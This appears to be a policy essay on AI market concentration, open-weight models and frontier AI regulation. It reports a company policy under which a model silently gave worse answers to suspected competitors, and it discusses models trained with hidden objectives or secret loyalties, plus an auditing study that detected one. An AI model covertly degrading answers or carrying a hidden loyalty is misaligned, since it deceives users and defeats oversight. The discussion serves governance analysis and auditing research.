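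If the American official is even partly right, open models limit the leaders' power only while the leaders let people use their best models. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. The leaders could make copying harder by releasing less, checking customers more strictly or degrading the answers they give suspected copiers.

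### The argument against a permissioned frontier

Anthropic has already tried the last of these. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, recounts that it adopted a policy under which Claude might silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems, then reversed the policy after researchers protested. He objects less to the policy than to the company's belief that it was entitled to make that decision. In their September advisory, the three security agencies recommended much the same tactic to every American AI company.

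Konwinski calls the danger a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the most advanced AI only if a handful of companies let them. He argues that this would harm safety as well as competition. In his view, medicine and aviation became safer because outsiders could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He adds that if AI could threaten all of humanity, more of the best researchers should be studying it. He also cites the internet, which Vint Cerf, Tim Berners-Lee and others made open for anyone to build on without permission, even though telephone and computer companies had every reason to keep its infrastructure closed.

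The internet shows the benefits of openness but is a poor guide to what open models would cost. A communication standard costs almost nothing to copy and can last for decades, while each new frontier model costs billions and needs replacing within months. Konwinski acknowledges this and proposes a research commons with public and charitable money, large amounts of compute and access to the best models. He concedes that even this would not match the budgets of the largest companies, but hopes scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas the companies overlook.

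His argument also doesn't require anyone to publish weights. A commons could let scientists examine a dangerous model without letting anyone download it. Scientists would still need permission, but they would get it from an institution that doesn't sell a competing product.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The strongest argument for keeping some models closed is that a release can't be undone. In June, a single letter took Fable off the market, but GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, couldn't be withdrawn that way because people all over the world may have copies. The House committees report that anyone can strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars in compute.

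Epoch AI tested what GLM-5.3 could do with Firefox security fixes. Firefox's programmers publish a fix before the update reaches users, and a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. According to the House committees, an American developer found in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

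Criminals also seem to be using open models. The committees cite public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean banks in late September and early October used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This doesn't show that the attacker would have failed without DeepSeek.

Defenders can download the same models, which helps organisations that aren't among the government's trusted partners. The lag also gives everyone some warning. If an open model will match Mythos's skills about five months later, the partners have that long to find and repair the worst flaws. But a small hospital may take longer than that to update its computers, and biological threats are harder to defend against because no software-style update can make people immune to a new virus.

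Open weights also remove a safeguard against governments. The Pentagon had to argue with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons because it wanted Anthropic's cooperation. Officials who download a model can ignore its developer. IANS reports that a Chinese military tender in July required a cyber training facility to integrate DeepSeek, and that a separate project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. A head of state planning a coup could train an open model to obey him personally, without persuading any AI executives. The model would be months behind the best closed ones, but that might not matter against citizens who had nothing better.

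### Who decides whether there will be more

A downloaded model can't be taken away, but developers can stop releasing new ones. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models for years, but Epoch AI's data list Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Three months later, Meta joined Nvidia, Microsoft and 22 other organisations in a public letter calling for wider use of open weights. More than 270 had signed by August, according to *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026). Nvidia and Microsoft profit when customers run open models on their chips and servers, so both have a commercial reason to want more open models.

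The best open models still come from a few Chinese companies, which may not be able to keep giving them away. The House committees found that the leading companies are making heavy losses and receive support from state investment funds and subsidised compute. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Alibaba keeps the weights of several Qwen models private.

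China's government has reasons to want open-weight releases to continue. The committees point to an official instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". But Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in a July speech, and that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two.

Beijing's draft export rules from October would restrict a model if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it had at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the ten most capable in the world. The top-ten threshold matters most for the leaders' power because it covers the models that could compete with theirs. 南风窗 explains that the rules exempt technology that is already public, including Kimi K3 and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max. Unreleased models would not be exempt. ChinaTechNews'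 *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, which suggests that officials can now examine a release in advance. The Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it can.

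American officials could also restrict Chinese open-weight models. The House chairmen want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and they also recommend an American open-weight initiative (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). A ban without a good American replacement would send customers back to the closed models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The August framework, by contrast, left open models out of its reviews.

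### Prices, political power and models kept inside

Open models limit what the leaders can charge. If an open model does a task for $1, and a closed model's better result is worth $3 more to the customer, the closed model's developer can't charge more than $4. For Airbnb's summaries, the extra value may be close to zero, so the leaders have little power over the price. For work that open models still fail at, the extra value can be enormous, so the limit hardly matters.

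Open models are a weaker limit on political power. They make it hard for a company or an official to deny ordinary AI to a critic, a small country or a rival business, which protects them from becoming so dependent on a supplier that they dare not refuse it. But open models would not stop a group with much stronger AI of its own. Scott predicts two tiers, with customisable models available everywhere and the most powerful systems owned by a few.

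That second tier would become more dangerous if the leaders stopped releasing their strongest models. Suppose open models stay four months behind the best public ones, and the leaders' private models are another six months ahead, making the full gap ten months. If capability doubled once a year, the private models would be about 1.8 times as capable as the open ones. If an intelligence explosion made it double every month, they would be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as capable. The followers would also be unable to learn from the private models' answers, so the gap in months would probably grow.

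Ordinary customers might not notice any of this. With no new closed models for sale, open models would catch up with the best ones on the market, prices would fall and the leaders would lose market share. The industry would look more competitive by the usual measures.

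## Whether more developers would be safer, and how rules could avoid favouring the leaders

Open-weight models let people use AI without relying on the leading companies, including people who want to do harm. Having more frontier developers involves a similar trade-off. It would be harder for a small group to dominate, but there would be more places where something could go disastrously wrong.

Suppose that each developer has a 3% chance every year of letting thieves steal a dangerous model, and that these chances are independent. The probability that at least one of *n* developers loses a model is

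1 − 0.97ⁿ

If each developer independently carried a 3% risk, the total risk would be 14% with five developers and 46% with twenty. The 3% is invented, but the total risk would rise with the number of developers unless each became much more careful.

A single developer would also have no domestic rival to race. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the expert survey on AI risks, argues that competition leaves companies and governments with little reason to slow down or spend enough on safety, according to the University of Queensland (2026). But he concludes that laws and treaties may become necessary, not that there should be fewer companies.

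Fewer developers are easier to monitor too, but there are already very few. Going from five developers to one would help an inspector much less than going from 500 to five. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By contrast, each product on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which limits exports of nuclear technology, has between six and 59 manufacturers.

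### Why the experts' two estimates don't settle it

Under business as usual, the experts surveyed gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% probability of causing catastrophic harm within five years, and power centralisation 18%. This difference does not establish that concentration is slightly worse, or that more developers would therefore be safer.

The difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty, since the two 95% intervals largely overlap. The order reverses for average severity, where competition scores 3.49 out of 5 and power centralisation 3.47. Different experts also produced the two figures, because each rated only risks within their own expertise.

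The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues define competitive dynamics as a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. If a company won such a race and then seized power, an expert could reasonably count the result under either category. Saeri and colleagues expect the catastrophes to be correlated but did not estimate how likely they were to happen together. Because their definition of competitive dynamics includes races between states, merging all American developers into one would remove only part of that risk.

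Most importantly, neither figure shows how the risk would change if there were fewer developers. Merging them would reduce the expected harm only if

(fall in racing risk) × (harm from a racing disaster) > (rise in power risk) × (harm from a power grab)

Suppose a merger cut the risk of a racing disaster by ten percentage points. If a power grab would be equally bad, the merger would be worthwhile as long as it raised the risk of one by less than ten points. If a permanent dictatorship would be a hundred times as bad, a rise of just 0.1 points would cancel the benefit. But a race could also end with AI that nobody controls, which might be just as permanent. Whether the merger is worthwhile depends on these judgements about harm at least as much as on the probabilities.

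### One project or several

The most extreme way to reduce racing would be to merge the leading developers into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers such a merger for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task. It concludes, though very uncertainly, that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

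Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies. He bases it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allied governments share the cost. The partnership would train one frontier model as a pilot, then larger ones if that went well. He ranks this proposal against private companies and a purely national project.

| Desired property | Private companies | One national project | Allied partnership |
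|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owners to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's own judgements and don't show how far apart the options are. The partnership ranks first on five of the seven properties, but that is little use if governments can't agree to create it.

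A single project would end most racing among Western companies, though Forethought points out that regulation could also reduce it. Competition also has safety benefits, since rivals examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling Western compute could give the United States a longer lead and more time for caution. But China might pool its own compute in response, and a project founded by politicians to beat China would be hard to pause. Belfield thinks that including allies would make the project less threatening, because an American president could not easily persuade them all to join a secret attack.

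**Security.** One project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 could reliably stop criminal gangs, let alone foreign intelligence services. But a single project would attract more determined attacks. In the example above, it would be less secure than five separate developers if those attacks raised its yearly chance of losing a model from 3% to more than 14%. The government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies, and Forethought sees no reason in principle why this would fail. Bringing in allies would give foreign spies more people to recruit, so Belfield would keep the data centres in the United States under American security.

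**Power grabs.** A national project would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose a hidden loyalty in its models. Competing companies have to sell good products to survive, but a national project would have no commercial need to sell its best systems. The government could order it to share access and accept outside checks, but the project's leaders could go back on a promise to share, and Forethought doubts that a project with so much power would keep obeying such rules.

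An allied partnership would be only partly better. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions and consult its partners, who could leave if they objected. Their departure would hurt because the chip supply chain can't function without companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan. But a president who already had a powerful model and the data centres to run it could keep using it even if they withheld future chips. In a later phase, Belfield would also merge the remaining private projects into the partnership and perhaps sell all the most advanced chips to it. New developers would then be unable to enter, however much they could pay.

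Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests stronger protections for a project of this kind. Democratic countries would have fixed shares of the votes, and the arrangement would expire on a set date. The fixed shares would give allies a real veto if the United States held less than a majority, so Washington would probably refuse such terms.

Some events since 2024 have strengthened the case for a single project. Forethought assumed in its 2024 analysis that governments could regulate racing between Western developers, but Congress has not passed any of its three main frontier AI bills. Forethought also put the risk of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and the leading companies have since had trouble controlling their strongest internal models. Other events have weakened the case. In June, one cabinet secretary took a company's best models off the market with a private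 letter. Customers could still turn to OpenAI and Google, but under a single project they would have had no other supplier.

Forethought also thinks that how well the arrangement is run probably matters much more than whether there is one project or several. So it is worth asking which rules could make several competing developers safer without protecting the current leaders.

### Publishing the rules and answering for them

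The government could publish what it expects of developers, so that private agreements don't turn into secret standards. The main drawback is that developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen. Officials could avoid this by publishing the rules and the criteria for passing but not the test questions, much as they have long done with export controls.

Publication would achieve more if someone were accountable for the decisions. The director of the National Security Agency now sets the threshold through a classified process. A civilian agency could testify publicly before Congress, give written reasons for its decisions and let companies appeal. It would need expert staff, and it could still grow too close to the companies it dealt with every day. Civilian status alone is not enough, since CAISI is a civilian body and reportedly had to pause its public reports.

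New York is about to try a version of this. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a new office in the state's financial regulator will receive safety reports from developers. From 2028, it must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders. The large developers will pay for the office, according to BillTrack50, which follows state legislation. The law takes effect in January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how independent the office will be.

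### Europe's openly drafted code

The European Union has already written a standard publicly. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how to fulfil them. Independent experts drafted the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Anyone could read the drafts, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on them.

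Signing the code is voluntary but gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed, along with several much smaller developers. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it knew what it was refusing and could look for another way to comply. American developers outside the August framework can't make that choice because they haven't seen the terms.

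The drafting process was open, but not everyone had equal influence. The drafters held separate workshops for model developers, and groups that monitor lobbying complained that the largest companies had the best access.

Smaller developers may still find the code fairly easy to follow. It allows simpler procedures for small companies, and its longest chapter, on safety and security, covers only the most powerful models. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, puts the threshold for the Act's stricter duties at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training. But no published comparison shows what the code has cost large and small signatories. The EU could not fine developers under these rules until August 2026, so signing is weak evidence that a company has changed what it does.

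A newcomer can also learn from its competitors' answers if they are public. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, points out that California makes developers publish information about their models, whereas the comparable European rules require them to disclose it to regulators. A start-up can read how Anthropic assesses its models and copy the useful parts instead of paying consultants for advice.

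### Duties that grow with the company

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act try to spare smaller developers by setting two thresholds. Basic duties depend on how much compute a company used to train a model, and the full duties also depend on the company's revenue.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Basic duties | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Same |
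| Full duties | Also annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A developer below the revenue threshold must report serious incidents and publish a few facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. A developer above the threshold must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and about every three months send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that New York's law exempts companies that only build products on other developers' models.

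If the full duties cost $20 million a year, the invented figure used earlier for a review, they would take 4% of revenue from a company at the $500 million threshold, compared with 20% from a company with revenue of $100 million. The threshold therefore spares smaller companies the heaviest burden. The real cost is probably far below $20 million, because neither law requires a company to pass a test.

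But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory that built a very powerful model and sold nothing would stay below $500 million in revenue, unless it belonged to a larger company. It would not have to send summaries of its internal risks to the state. It might not have to publish anything either, because the duty to publish facts about a model begins only when the developer makes it available to others. The laws would then be weakest against the private use of powerful AI that could make a takeover possible.

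Compute is an imperfect measure too. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a fixed threshold catches smaller companies as compute gets cheaper and misses capable models that needed less of it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, nearly matched GPT-5 but, by Epoch AI's estimate, used too little compute to meet California's threshold or even Europe's lower one. Epoch AI's more speculative estimate for GPT-5 also falls below California's threshold.

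Developers could also manipulate the compute count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include failed training runs, or the compute used to produce artificial training data. They suggest basing the rules on a company's total yearly spending on AI research or compute. Such rules would cover a laboratory that sells nothing, but they would miss a small company that developed a dangerous capability cheaply.

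Legislators gave up some safety to make the burden lighter. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official bill analysis, records that they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and cut the largest fine from $10 million. New York made similar changes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state had planned fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. At its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in enough to cover California's reduced maximum fine in about eleven minutes.

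National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) sets out what California's law requires of companies. Nobody has published data on how well they comply or whether the law has helped newcomers compete.

### Public money for testing and compute

If taxpayers paid for safety tests, developers would not have to, and the testers would not depend on the companies for their fees. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build this testing capacity now, before they know which rules they will need. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year, so the cost to the public would also be small by the industry's standards.

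Among developers, free testing would mostly help those that reach a dangerous level of capability on a small budget. The main benefit would be tests that the public could trust.

Public compute addresses the much larger cost of training. SB 53 sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably at the University of California, for research that benefits the public. The state legislature still has to provide the money, and the plan is due by 1 January 2027.

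A CalCompute cluster of any likely size would be useful for research but far too small to support a new frontier developer. At the $210,000 a year assumed earlier for an eight-chip server, $100 million would rent about 3,800 chips for a year. Belfield expected a frontier training run in 2030 to need tens of millions of chips of a somewhat older type. University researchers could use CalCompute to look for flaws in existing models, but they would still need the leading companies' permission to study the closed ones.

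### Competing verifiers

A single government tester could become slow, or too attached to the methods of the companies it knows best. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. A company with an unusual safety method could choose a body that understood it.

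However, the legal protection might favour the leaders. Suppose certification costs $20 million a year and saves a developer an average of $1 per customer in expected lawsuits. A developer with 100 million customers would gain a net $80 million a year by taking part. One with a million customers would lose $19 million, so it would stay out and remain exposed to lawsuits. Victims of misuse could also find it harder to get compensation.

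Verifiers might also compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Ball recognises this danger and wants the government to supervise the verifiers.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing about how to keep verifiers honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors re-checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The same approach could make AI verifiers more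 honest. But it would stop developers from seeking out a verifier that understands an unusual method, and that freedom is much of the appeal of Ball's plan.

### Checks inside the companies

More competition and fairer rules would not stop an executive from secretly training a model to obey him. The state laws offer little protection against this. They define catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. An executive who used a loyal model to take over a government would be providing the human oversight. Both laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government.

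California protects some safety staff who report dangers to the authorities, but an engineer who found strange instructions in the training data might not qualify. Large developers must describe how they prevent unauthorised changes to unreleased models, even by insiders. This requirement might not cover a change that the chief executive had authorised.

Companies could require people from several departments to approve any change to how they train a model. They could also keep a record that no single person can alter, and outside auditors could then inspect both the record and the model. This would slow researchers who run many experiments a day, and it would fail if all the approvers were loyal to the same person.

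Audits of the model itself have worked at least once. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Samuel Marks trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would therefore need deep access to the company's systems. The test was easier than a real case, because the teams knew something was wrong and nobody at the company was trying to mislead them.

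Even a model with no hidden loyalty could give its owner too much power if nobody else had anything close to it. Forethought suggests requiring the leading developer to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If it grew fifteenfold a year, the competitors would be behind by

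ln(10) / ln(15) ≈ 0.85 years

or about ten months. In an intelligence explosion, effective compute could grow tenfold in weeks, and competitors could then buy the weights after weeks. The rule would limit the gap in capability, whereas a fixed waiting period limits only the gap in time.

No government has tried this. Developers would have less reason to invest in a lead they had to share, and regulators would need to measure effective compute, which is even harder to define than ordinary compute. Every company that bought the weights would also have to guard them, giving thieves more targets.
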